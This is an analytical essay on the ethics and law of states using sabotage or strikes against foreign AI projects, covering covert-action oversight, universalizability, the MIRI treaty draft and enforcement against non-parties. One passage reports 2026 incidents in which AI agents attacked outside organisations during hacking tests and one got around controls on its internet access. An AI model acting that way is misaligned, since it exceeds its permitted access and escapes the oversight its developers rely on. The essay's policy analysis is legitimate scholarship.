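Some philosophers think the traditional criteria for war are too blunt for small uses of force. Michael Walzer suggested in 2006 that such acts needed their own theory, which he called *jus ad vim*, Latin for the justice of using force. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed the idea in 2013, using examples such as drone strikes and no-fly zones. They argued that limited force does less damage than war and is more predictable, so a state may use it before exhausting every alternative to war, provided that the state has a just cause and the act is unlikely to escalate.

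The philosopher Helen Frowe replied in 2016 that the new theory is redundant, because the ordinary requirement of necessity already favours a small act that would work over a war, and proportionality already includes the danger of escalation. Other critics fear that a separate, looser standard would encourage governments to use force more often, because each act seems minor.

Frowe's argument is persuasive for A's case. The expected-deaths calculation for a missile strike already included the chance of war, and A could use the same calculation for sabotage, with a smaller chance of war. A special theory would help A only by letting it sabotage B before asking for an inspection, and A has no good reason not to ask first when it has a year.

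A single act of sabotage might also achieve little, since B could restart the training run. Treverton (1989), in *Imposing a Standard*, proposes that presidents considering covert action ask what they will do if the first intervention fails. A would have to repeat the sabotage, perhaps for years, or turn to something more violent. It should therefore judge the whole campaign it expects to conduct, because many small acts can add up to a long conflict that no legislature has approved.

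### Review behind closed doors

A democracy can let a few legislators or judges review operations it keeps secret from the public. In the United States, the president must approve each covert action in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or in extraordinary cases only eight congressional leaders. Congress cannot veto an operation, but it can refuse to fund it. A 2018 law treats secret military cyber operations as ordinary military activity, which requires no finding, so the military may be able to sabotage an AI project under weaker rules than the CIA would face.

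Closed review has some advantages over public debate. James Madison thought the delegates who wrote the US Constitution changed their minds more readily because they met in secret and had no public position to defend. The Stanford entry also cites evidence that experts on central bank boards are less willing to dissent when they know the minutes will be published. Legislators who doubted A's case for sabotage might press officials harder in private, where nobody could accuse them of weakness towards B.

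But, as Sagar points out, the executive runs the intelligence agencies day to day, so it has great influence over what reviewers see. Judges face the same difficulty. A secret American court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The judges relied on what the government told them, and nobody argued the other side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

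A's reviewers would therefore need their own technical experts, direct access to the raw intelligence, and an advocate with security clearance whose job was to argue against the operation. They would also need the power to stop the operation. Even then, the reviewers would all be citizens of A, so their approval would not satisfy Buchanan and Keohane, who want a diverse body of states to hear the case.

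### A public doctrine and a date for disclosure

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whom Sagar discusses, would let the government hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself. Citizens must know that it is hiding details. They can decide in advance whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards.

Sagar doubts that the rule would restrain anyone, because the executive decides how much harm disclosure would do. For decades American officials refused to reveal even the total intelligence budget. Colby told Congress that publishing a single figure would lead to questions about what it included and why it had changed, and soon to a description of secret activities. A government pressed for reasons may offer only very general ones.

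MAIM's advocates can't easily use this excuse, because deterrence already requires them to explain the threat to rivals. Britain's National Cyber Force published its principles in 2023 while keeping its operations secret, so a public doctrine is feasible. To be useful, A's doctrine would have to be specific enough for a reviewer to tell when an operation had broken it. For example, it could require a prior request for inspection and forbid any operation likely to disrupt a hospital.

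Disclosure afterwards would let others check whether officials had followed the doctrine. In *Covert Operations*, Cole describes a similar duty under the theory of "dirty hands", which holds that leaders must sometimes do wrong to prevent something worse. Under this theory, leaders who order certain covert operations must later admit their guilt publicly and explain why they acted. Cole notes that the just war tradition is stricter and constrains the act itself. Under that tradition, an unnecessary operation is unacceptable even if leaders later confess to it.

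Delay can make disclosure almost useless. In 1953 the CIA helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister. The State Department's official history series covered the period in a volume published in 1989, but left out the CIA's part. Historians protested, and in 1991 Congress required the series to be thorough and reliable, and to appear within 30 years of the events. The department did not publish its fuller volume on Iran until 2017, when hardly anyone responsible for the coup was alive to answer for it.

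In practice, democracies often learn of abuses from leaks. The Reagan administration hid its arms sales to Iran from Congress, and a Lebanese magazine exposed them in 1986. Sagar thinks democracies depend heavily on such leaks, and he is uneasy about this because it requires private individuals and institutions to act well. Someone who leaked A's plans too early could also endanger a spy or start the crisis that secrecy was meant to prevent.

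Before it acts, A should therefore set a date for disclosing the operation, perhaps two years afterward, and let only an independent body postpone it. The body could withhold a spy's name and still confirm that the sabotage took place. B's company could then claim compensation, and B could withdraw any accusation it had made against another country.

Treverton thinks a president should also ask whether an operation "could stand exposure in midstream". A's officials should assume that B will discover the sabotage while it is under way, and decide whether they could defend it to B, to their own legislature and to any country it had harmed. If exposure would probably lead to war, A must count that danger against the operation, however confident its agencies are that they can keep it secret.

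## Whether every state could be allowed the same right

If State A published the conditions under which it would disable a foreign AI project, State B could adopt the same doctrine. The simplest version would let any state use force against a foreign AI project that it reasonably believes threatens catastrophe.

"Any state" gives the right to rivals as well as allies. "Reasonably believes" allows a state to be wrong, provided its evidence was good. "Catastrophe" could mean human extinction or domination by a rival, unless the norm rules one of them out. "Foreign" lets a government bomb a project abroad while permitting the same work at home. If the government thinks the work might kill everyone, it ought to stop its own comparable projects first, because the location of the data centre shouldn't matter.

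### Acceptance and consequences

Universalizability requires a state to claim only rights that it could accept every other state having in similar circumstances. It resembles Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. If state A claimed a right to bomb state B's data centre, A would have to accept that B could rightly bomb A's on equally good evidence. A could accept this without welcoming an attack, just as someone can hope to avoid arrest and still accept that the police may arrest anyone, including him, on good evidence.

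Governments often fail this test. McMahan notes that the Bush administration's main grounds for attacking Iraq in self-defence were that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and had made threats. Critics replied that the same was true of the United States, yet no one in the administration would have conceded that Iraq, Iran or North Korea could attack the United States preventively. The administration could answer that only unjust threats count, but McMahan observes that most people think their own country's threats are just and the threats it faces are unjust.

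A rule consequentialist asks instead whether the world would be better if states generally followed the norm. In his 2004 article *Preventive War*, David Luban specifies that this means most states follow it most of the time. If every state always obeyed, the best rule would probably be pacifism, but a workable rule has to allow for states that break it.

A norm can give every party the same right and still have bad results, or have good results without giving every party the same right. Two proud men might each accept the other's right to challenge him to a duel, even though permitting duels leads to more pointless deaths. Letting one wise state police all the others might save lives, but that state would claim a right it denied to everyone else.

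### Luban's case against a general licence

Luban thinks a general licence for preventive war would cause too many wars. It would permit more wars over distant threats, which governments are worst at judging. Reasonable people disagree about such threats, frightened leaders often misjudge them, and the rival's leaders may not yet know what they will do. The licence would also make rivals legitimate targets for each other. Luban's examples are India and Pakistan, a pair he takes from Henry Kissinger, and the United States and the Soviet Union.

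Dishonest governments would also abuse the licence to use preventive force, but Luban gives this less weight because his other objections apply even when every government is sincere. A ban on attacking first gives states a fairly clear signal to watch for. Without the ban, ordinary decisions such as buying weapons or forming alliances could become grounds for war, and in the case of AI, so could building a data centre.

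He makes an exception for rogue states, meaning violent, militaristic states that are growing more dangerous. He has Hitler's Germany in mind, and argues that such a state's conduct can make an attack so probable that waiting until it is imminent adds little. He would allow only the threatened state to strike first, not a third party.

Luban doesn't think a small yearly risk can meet this standard by adding up over time. If a state has a 10% chance of attacking each year, its chance of attacking within *n* years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 80% after a little more than 15 years. But a 10% yearly chance suggests that the state has no present plan to attack, so he would look instead at its record, policies and likely intentions. By the same reasoning, a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would not justify a strike this year.

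The exception doesn't cover A's fear of an accident, because Luban excludes threats that don't arise from the target's intentions. He argues that if such threats counted, states could attack a country for emitting greenhouse gases. He also excludes threats to a country's prosperity, because counting them would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. So a state that only feared losing its lead in AI couldn't use the exception either.

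Governments would also disagree about which states are rogue, because each would apply the criteria to its enemies. Luban himself later wrote that the United States "can reasonably be suspected of veering toward rogue status", according to Byrne (2011), who reviewed a collection of essays on preemption. The rule that only the threatened state may act would restrain no state if the threat was human extinction, because every state would be a potential victim.

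### Rodin's objection from equal rights

David Rodin, an Oxford philosopher who contributed to the same collection, finds it plausible that a right to preventive war would be destabilising. But he told William Gildea, in the podcast episode *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?* (2026), that there is little good evidence about the long-term effects of such rules. He relies more on an argument about rights. People start with equal rights not to be attacked, and one person gains a right to use force against another only when the other upsets this equality by doing something wrong.

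In Rodin's example, he has been having an affair with a violently jealous man's wife, and he sees the man looking through papers that include a letter about it. Even if Rodin were nearly certain that the man would find the letter and try to kill him, he would not be justified in killing the man first, because the man has only looked through some papers. But suppose the man had already started a machine that would kill Rodin in a year. Rodin could then use force immediately if he would have no later chance to stop it. B's developers would resemble the man who started the machine only if their present work had already set the disaster in motion and they were responsible for a wrong in doing so.

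Defenders of prevention can reply that a state which declares hostile intentions and prepares weapons has already done wrong, just as people who conspire to commit a crime have. Rodin answers with what he calls the conspiracy paradox. A state with a published doctrine of preventive war has also declared that it will attack and prepared to do so. If intention and preparation are enough to make a state a legitimate target, then a state with such a doctrine is also a legitimate target.

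MAIM has the same problem. A government that adopted it would announce that it was ready to attack certain foreign projects and would develop the means to do so. The rule it used to justify those attacks would then also allow its rivals to attack it first.

Byrne reports that Luban tries to refute the paradox. One possible answer is that police who plan to arrest a gang are not conspirators, because only the gang's plan is wrongful. This answer works when outsiders can tell which side is the gang. Rodin doubts that they can when two suspicious states are both preparing for war, since each can say it is only responding to the other.

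### How mutual fear works

The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Luban cites, described how two people can each have to shoot in self-defence because the other might do the same. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen with AI projects.

Suppose an attack by B would cost A 100 points, while striking first would cost A 30, mostly because of the war that would follow. A does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack by B is above 30%. A believes there is a 20% chance that B will attack because it fears A's AI project, so on that basis A should wait. But if both states have a right to preventive force, B might also attack because it expects A to do so. If A puts the chance of this at 15% when B isn't worried about the project itself, the total becomes:

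0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32, or 32%

A now has reason to strike first. B can make the same calculation about A. The more likely an attack by A seems, the more reason B has to strike, which puts A in more danger. This can happen even if neither government wants war or lies about its evidence.

Nuclear weapons could break this cycle by making a first strike much more harmful to the attacker. If A lost 60 points by striking first instead of 30, it would wait. Powerful states have often let rivals rise without attacking them, as Britain did when the United States overtook it economically. Mutual fear doesn't make war inevitable, but a right to act on that fear would remove one of the restraints on war.

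### A simulation in which prevention does well

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) disputes the claim that giving every state a right to preventive war would mean more war. He ran computer tournaments in which two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some players used versions of tit-for-tat, which answers an attack with an attack, while others sometimes struck first when the opponent was about to attack. The preventive players often did better than the tit-for-tat players, and with some settings both sides suffered less destruction in total. Dipert also warns that a state that publicly renounced preventive war would encourage its enemies to prepare an attack.

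Dipert's results depended heavily on accuracy. When much more than about 10% of preventive attacks were mistaken, the total amount of destruction rose, although the exact limit varied with the settings. In the earlier example of suspected AI projects, 69% of the projects that one agency flagged were harmless, as were 36% of those that two independent agencies flagged. Both figures are far above Dipert's limit of roughly 10%.

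The simulation can also set how often preventive players make mistakes, because the program has access to the opponent's next move. A government doesn't know its own error rate. Dipert acknowledges that his model is idealised. The model does show that a general right to prevention need not increase destruction if states judge threats accurately enough, but there is no sign that they could do so for AI.

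### What the norm would permit against American projects

The norm applies regardless of nationality, so a government using it would start with whichever projects seemed most dangerous. In 2026 many of these were American. That September, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had the top models on an index by Artificial Analysis, which compares AI systems.

American developers had also reported that their systems were breaking into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer.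 In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around controls on its internet access.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and the companies investigated them and responded. But a Chinese official could cite them as evidence that American developers were losing control of their systems, and it would be better evidence than A has about B. TechRadar, which mentions American models attacking third parties, asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself. An American official who accepts the norm would have to say yes if China's evidence was good enough. To argue that it wasn't, the official would have to give reasons that would also protect Chinese projects.

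The companies' pauses are a reason against using force, because a developer that stops after a warning may not need anyone else to stop it. Their disclosures also make them easier to accuse than developers that work in secret. If states treated such disclosures as grounds for attack, developers would have a strong reason to hide their failures.

Global Times warned in its editorial on Jacob Stokes's CNAS report that the "global digital order" would collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs could be labelled a strategic threat. This is close to a universalizability argument, since it concerns what would follow if any government could apply the label. The editorial does not claim that China would be entitled to bomb American data centres in return.

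The Global Times editorial treated an option in a think-tank report as the latest stage of American efforts to contain China's technology, rather than as a response to a danger both countries share. An editorial in a state-run newspaper is not a government statement, and Global Times had an interest in making the report sound as alarming as possible. But if Chinese officials read such proposals the same way, an official American doctrine would probably make them fear an attack long before anyone planned one.

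### Three narrower norms

A government might accept these objections and propose a norm that allows force in fewer cases. The table compares the broad norm with three alternatives.

| When a state may use force | Who judges | Could an American project have qualified in 2026? | How could a project avoid attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reasonably believes a project threatens catastrophe | The state that wants to attack | Yes, in the eyes of a frightened government | By stopping, or by convincing its rivals that it is safe |
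| The project is uncontrolled | The state that wants to attack | Yes, during the Hugging Face attack | By keeping control and proving it |
| The project's government has refused inspection | That state, unless an independent body makes the request | Only after a refused request | By admitting inspectors |
| Other states have collectively authorised force | The authorising body | Not through the Security Council, where the United States has a veto | By convincing that body that it is safe |

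"Uncontrolled" could mean that a system has already escaped its developers' control. This would rule out strikes based only on a prediction, but the right might arise too late to be useful. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that they were probably its own. A foreign government would have been unlikely to identify them sooner. "Uncontrolled" could also mean that the developers cannot show that they will keep control. That would probably cover every project near superintelligence, including any run by the attacker.

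If force were allowed only after the project's government had refused an inspection, that government could avoid attack by agreeing to one, which would reduce mutual fear. This rule would also partly answer Rodin, since the government would have done something before anyone used force against it. But a refusal is wrong only if the government had a duty to agree. McMahan argues that if Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in breach of its 1991 ceasefire agreement, that breach could have helped make it liable to preventive attack. The earlier offence must be of a kind that can justify defensive force, which rules out tax fraud, for example.

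B has accepted no comparable duty, and it could have innocent reasons to refuse inspections, such as protecting trade secrets. To claim the right, A would also have to accept the same inspections and the same consequences for refusing them. Otherwise A could demand access that no government would grant and use the refusal as a pretext for force.

Collective authorisation deals best with mutual fear, because a frightened government could not act on its own judgment and its rival would have less reason to expect a sudden attack. In the collection that Byrne reviews, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong would allow preventive war against a rogue state that threatens to use weapons of mass destruction, provided that an impartial body approves and someone pays reparations if the intelligence proves wrong. The political scientist Neta Crawford disagrees, arguing that preventive force undermines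 the international order even when the Security Council authorises it. Her objection is weaker when the force is meant to prevent an accident that could kill everyone, because preserving the international order would be of little use if no one survived.

A rule that requires the Security Council's approval would also formally treat every state alike, but it would favor the permanent members because they have vetoes. India or Brazil could reasonably say that it had not accepted the same rule as China and the United States.

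The most defensible norm would combine the three restrictions. It would allow force only if there was strong evidence that developers were losing control, their government had refused inspections it was bound to accept, and a body that applied the same standard to every state had approved. Henry Shue proposes similar conditions for an early attack. The attack would have to be urgent and do no more than eliminate the danger, the intelligence would have to be well verified, and the principles behind the attack would have to be internationally acceptable. Shue thinks even these conditions would be extremely hard to meet.

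### Whether some states deserve a greater right

The best argument for an unequal right is that some governments are better judges than others. Police officers and surgeons may do things that other citizens may not. These rights can still be universal, because anyone who is trained and accepts supervision can acquire them. Similarly, a norm could give the right to any state with a free press, independent courts and a good record. Buchanan and Keohane's proposed coalition of democracies relied on such differences between states, though they later decided that its risks were too great.

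Dipert cites John Rawls's view that liberal democracies rarely go to war for bad reasons. To justify a right to preventive force, a government would have to show, more specifically, that states like it are good at judging distant dangers. The United States and Britain were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003 despite having a free press and independent courts. No state has a record of judging which AI projects will escape control, so none can yet show that it judges this well.

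The state would also have to show that it is impartial. A government with its own frontier AI project would gain from destroying a rival's, a conflict of interest that police officers don't usually have with suspects. It could reduce this conflict by pausing its own project and opening it to inspectors before seeking approval for a strike.

If state A claims the right to use preventive force against foreign AI projects, someone other than A's government would have to set the standard for holding that right and decide which states meet it. A would also have to accept the result if another state met the standard better than A did. If that state judged A's own project too dangerous, A would have to concede that the other state could legitimately use force against it.

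## Enforcing an AI treaty against states that have not joined

A treaty could set one standard for AI projects and provide for inspectors to apply it to every member. But if State A joined and State B did not, A would have to explain how a treaty that B never accepted could give A a right to stop B's project.

### The MIRI draft

The most complete draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They offer it as an example for governments to revise, and they acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

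The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. It limits training runs by the number of basic arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that they use:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, members ban the run. For further training of a model that already exists, the ban starts at 10²³.

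These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and his co-authors chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

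Within 120 days, members would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total, and place it under monitoring. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so owners of smaller clusters could not easily cheat. Members would track new chips from the factory onwards. They would also have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body.

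The United States and China would be the Council's first members, and each would have a veto. Other states could suggest amendments, but the Council could adopt or reject them without a vote of the membership.

### What the draft would do to non-parties

Under Article I, members promise not to build superintelligence and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop non-parties from building it. MIRI explains that the article does not oblige members themselves to enforce the ban on non-parties.

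Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any non-party. They would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, a category that starts at the 28-nanometre technology used in many ordinary electronic products. A non-party could still rent computing power in a monitored data centre, though Scher and his co-authors note that members could stop this too.

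Article XII lets a single member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to. These actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, and they must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or use the treaty as a pretext for regime change. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

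These restraints are real, but they protect non-parties much less than members. Under Article II, unauthorised development over the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If B trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, A could treat the size of the run as evidence of B's aim, even though developers elsewhere had already trained much larger models without disaster. A low limit is a sensible trigger for an inspection, but using it to trigger an attack would produce many false alarms.

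B would also have no right to a hearing. Under Article XI, a member accused by another member has five days to explain itself and can ask the Council to look into misuse of Protective Actions. The article gives non-parties neither right. The Council may ask a non-party for information, but nothing requires it to ask before a member attacks.

The draft requires members to try gentler measures first, such as sanctions and visa bans, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The attacking state would decide whether the exception applied. Because the draft assumes that superintelligence could arrive quickly and kill everyone, a frightened government could call almost any large project time-sensitive.

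### The comparison with a wartime coalition

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), by a member of the same team, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition. The Western Allies joined the Soviet Union against Hitler despite their hatred of communism, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. If American and Chinese leaders came to fear superintelligence as much as these rivals feared their common enemies, they might cooperate too.

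The comparison also explains why the draft includes force. Nonproliferation agreements mostly keep dangerous technology away from new owners, whereas MIRI wants to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating it. MIRI expects that threats will not deter some powerful actors from seeking the wealth and power of superintelligence, so the coalition would have to defeat their projects. It concedes that critics could argue that the threat is not clear, not external or not defeatable.

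Those concessions matter a great deal for states that have not joined. Hitler's armies were invading other countries, so the Allies did not need a treaty to justify fighting them. B has attacked nobody, so its position is closer to that of a neutral state. In August 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union invaded neutral Iran, partly to secure a supply route. Their war against Germany was just, but it gave them no authority over Iran. The comparison explains why rivals might join a treaty, but not what they may do to a state that stays out.

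### Treaties bind only states that consent

As a general rule, under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 requires the third state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing, so A could not treat B's silence as agreement.

The rule still lets members decide their own conduct. They can agree not to sell chips to B, as long as this breaks no other promise to B, such as a trade agreement. But their agreement cannot remove B's protection from attack.

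Article XII might even make the whole agreement void. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart. Most lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a norm, and Article 44 of the Convention does not allow a court to strike out the offending clause and keep the rest. Governments could avoid the problem by interpreting Article XII to permit only attacks that are already lawful, but then it would give them no new right against B.

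Members have a much stronger claim against a state that joins and later leaves than against one that never joined, because the departing state accepted the terms of exit when it joined. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Members could fairly hold it to that promise.

### Three ways round the rule

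A treaty rule can bind states that have not joined the treaty if it becomes customary law, which happens when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In 1969 the International Court of Justice rejected an argument by Denmark and the Netherlands that West Germany had to follow a rule in a seabed convention it had signed but not ratified. The court accepted that such a rule could become custom, but only with very widespread support, including from the states whose interests it especially affected. For AI, those would be the states with frontier projects. A state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is also generally exempt, and B would surely object.

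American officials would find it awkward to argue that customary law binds B to an AI treaty it has not joined, because the United States has rejected a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and more than 70 have since joined. The United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join and would not accept that the treaty contributed to customary law.

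A Security Council resolution would be more effective, because every UN member has already agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004, requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It therefore bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India complained that the Council was legislating for the world. But the resolution did not restrict states' own weapons or authorise force against states that failed to comply.

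The Council went further with North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Resolution 1718 ordered it to give up its weapons and follow the obligations of treaty members. Scher and his co-authors cite this resolution as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn. It is a good precedent for binding such a state to a treaty's terms, but the authority to do so came from the Council. The resolution imposed sanctions but did not authorize force, and North Korea kept its weapons.

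The third argument, which does not depend on any treaty or resolution, is that no state has a right to endanger everyone, so B's sovereignty never covered a project that might kill people in every country. International law partly supports this. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farms in the United States, and ordered compensation and limits on the smelter. B would similarly have a duty to control serious dangers that spread from its territory.

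But A may not be entitled to enforce that duty itself. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 sailors died. Britain then swept the channel without Albania's permission. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania had broken its duty to warn ships of the mines, but it also held, unanimously, that Britain's minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty. Those mines had already killed people, while the danger from B's project is a prediction.

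The claim is stronger as a moral argument. If B's project really were likely to kill everyone, B could hardly object that it had never signed the treaty. But that argument would apply equally if there were no treaty, and A would still have to prove the danger, since the treaty members' vote for a limit would not prove it.

### How earlier regimes treated outsiders

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto to protect them. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the plan failed.

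Baruch's proposal is a poor precedent for punishing non-parties. He wanted to stop states from using a veto to escape punishment for breaking their "solemn agreements", so the penalties applied only to states that had made such agreements. The MIRI draft instead gives both superpowers a veto, which makes it easier for them to join but nearly impossible for the Council to penalise either.

The NPT has 191 parties, but they do not claim that it binds India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned them and several governments imposed sanctions, but neither state had breached the treaty. Members mainly responded to outsiders by withholding nuclear supplies, and in 2008 the main suppliers exempted India even from these restrictions. India had long objected that the treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons.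 A ban on superintelligence that also bound the superpowers would largely avoid this objection.

Members of an AI treaty could stop smuggled chips without claiming authority over states that have not joined, much as members of the Proliferation Security Initiative stop weapons. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded an unflagged ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let the cargo go because it had no legal right to seize it. President Bush started the initiative the next year, and more than 100 states now use it to cooperate against illicit shipments of weapons and their parts. They search ships in their own ports and waters, and search other ships with permission from the state whose flag the ship flies.

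The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the banned chemicals with non-parties. Members can exempt a non-party that proves it is complying, so even a state that dislikes the treaty can avoid the penalty. Every UN member eventually joined. The MIRI draft could accommodate a similar exemption. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but admits nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement, and Scher and his co-authors suggest a similar arrangement for its chip industry. Members could offer the same terms to any non-party.

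### Whether wide membership gives authority

If 150 states joined the treaty, they could put far more pressure on B than A could alone, but their consent would not count as B's. If those states banned large training runs and the United States and China refused to join, few officials in Washington or Beijing would accept that the members could legitimately bomb American or Chinese data centres.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick considered a similar problem, in which a private protection agency has nearly everyone in an area as a client. He asked whether the agency may stop the remaining people from doing things that put its clients at too much risk. He thought it may, as long as it compensates those people for the disadvantage. But he denied that its size gives it a special right, because he thought anyone may resist such risks and the large agency is the one with the power to do so.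 On this view, wide membership makes a treaty's members better able to stop B's project, but their right to stop it depends on how dangerous the project is.

B may owe the members something because their restraint makes B safer, but a duty to do its share would not be enough to justify an attack. A citizen who refuses to pay taxes treats others unfairly, yet the state may not use lethal force against him for it. The argument that B has such a duty draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' obedience to shared rules have a duty to obey in turn. Nozick answered that nobody can place you under an obligation by giving you a benefit you never asked for. His answer is less convincing when the benefit is survival, which B needs as much as anyone.

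Wide membership can improve the evidence if many governments have examined the danger independently. But many members of the coalition proposed in the MIRI draft would probably rely on American and Chinese intelligence.

The treaty's terms also matter. If B had helped draft them, it could not complain that others had imposed them, although attending a conference would not amount to agreeing to the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, B would have reason to stay out even if it shared the fear of superintelligence, because two other governments would control the rules.

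Sharing benefits would meet Nozick's demand for compensation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), an earlier draft, commits members to ensuring that the benefits of safe AI reach the whole world. MIRI's team would give member states access to the coalition's computing clusters and proposes technical help for poorer countries. It would offer these benefits mostly to induce states to join, and would withhold chips from those that stay out. Members may reasonably withhold chips they cannot monitor, but they have no such reason to withhold medical advances.

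Equal inspections would make the most difference. If A had stopped its own frontier training and opened its data centres, B could no longer suspect that A only wanted to keep its lead. If A then offered B the same inspections without requiring it to join, B's refusal would be harder to excuse, but it would still not amount to consent or prove that B's system was dangerous.

### From trade limits to force

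In a post about states outside the treaty, MIRI's team describes responses that escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. The post does not specify what members must prove before they escalate. The table below lists conditions for escalation that would fit the tests of evidence, necessity and equal treatment.

| Response to a non-party | What members need first | Who may decide |
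|---|---|---|
| Withhold AI chips and the machines that make them | An offer to lift the limits if the state accepts the inspections that members accept | Each member |
| Intercept smuggled chips | Evidence about the particular shipment | The state whose port, waters or flag is involved |
| Broader sanctions | Evidence of a large unmonitored project, and a refusal to explain it or admit inspectors | Each member, within its other treaties |
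| Order the state to stop and admit inspectors | A finding that the project threatens international peace | The Security Council |
| Sabotage that injures nobody | Defiance of that order, and evidence that the system itself will be dangerous | The Security Council |
| Kinetic strike | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe, and proof that sabotage would fail | The Security Council |

Harsher responses also require a different kind of evidence, so meeting the standard for one response should not count as meeting it for the next. A large unmonitored cluster is enough reason to withhold more chips, since members cannot tell what B would do with them. To justify sabotage, members would need to know that B's system was likely to cause a disaster.

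Scher et al. cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for Protective Actions. Iraq had accepted inspections after the 1991 Gulf War and then obstructed them, so the attackers had better grounds than a treaty member would have against a state that never joined. But investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile years before the bombing. The inspectors left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years.

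In an emergency, members could shorten the deadlines without skipping stages. Under the MIRI draft, members have five days to answer an accusation and 24 hours to open a site. They could give B the same deadlines. A government that wants to act sooner should have to show why it cannot wait six days.

Wide membership could also make force less necessary. MIRI's team argues that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies would control almost all production of advanced chips, and that the chips outside it would wear out or become obsolete. If so, most non-parties could not complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time, and members would seldom need to attack them. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the rule on others, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Sanctions and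 negotiations would have at least that long to work, unless a breakthrough in algorithms reduced the need for chips.

Trade limits could stop states outside the treaty, except those that already had large stocks of chips or could make their own. At present, those are mainly the United States and China. If either stayed out, members would have the greatest need for force against that state, but using it could start a nuclear war.

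## Who should decide, and how they should answer for it

Someone outside State A's government has to judge its case against State B, whether State A relies on a treaty or on the UN Charter. Buchanan and Keohane propose that a diverse group of states hear the evidence before an attack and that an impartial body review it afterwards. They designed this scheme for weapons and massacres, and it is harder to run for AI. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto Security Council action against their own projects. The states hearing a case may have only weeks to decide it. A successful strike also destroys the system whose behaviour was in dispute, so reviewers cannot examine it to see who was right.

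### Who may bring a case

Letting any state bring a case makes more sense than allowing only states that want to use force to do so, because a disaster could reach every state and most have no means of attacking B. A small state could then ask for an inspection without anyone threatening a strike.

Governments might, however, bring weak cases to see a rival's trade secrets. To discourage this, the body running the procedure could hear a case only from a state that opens its own comparable projects to the same inspectors. This would place no burden on a state with no frontier project, but A would have to accept the scrutiny it wanted for B.

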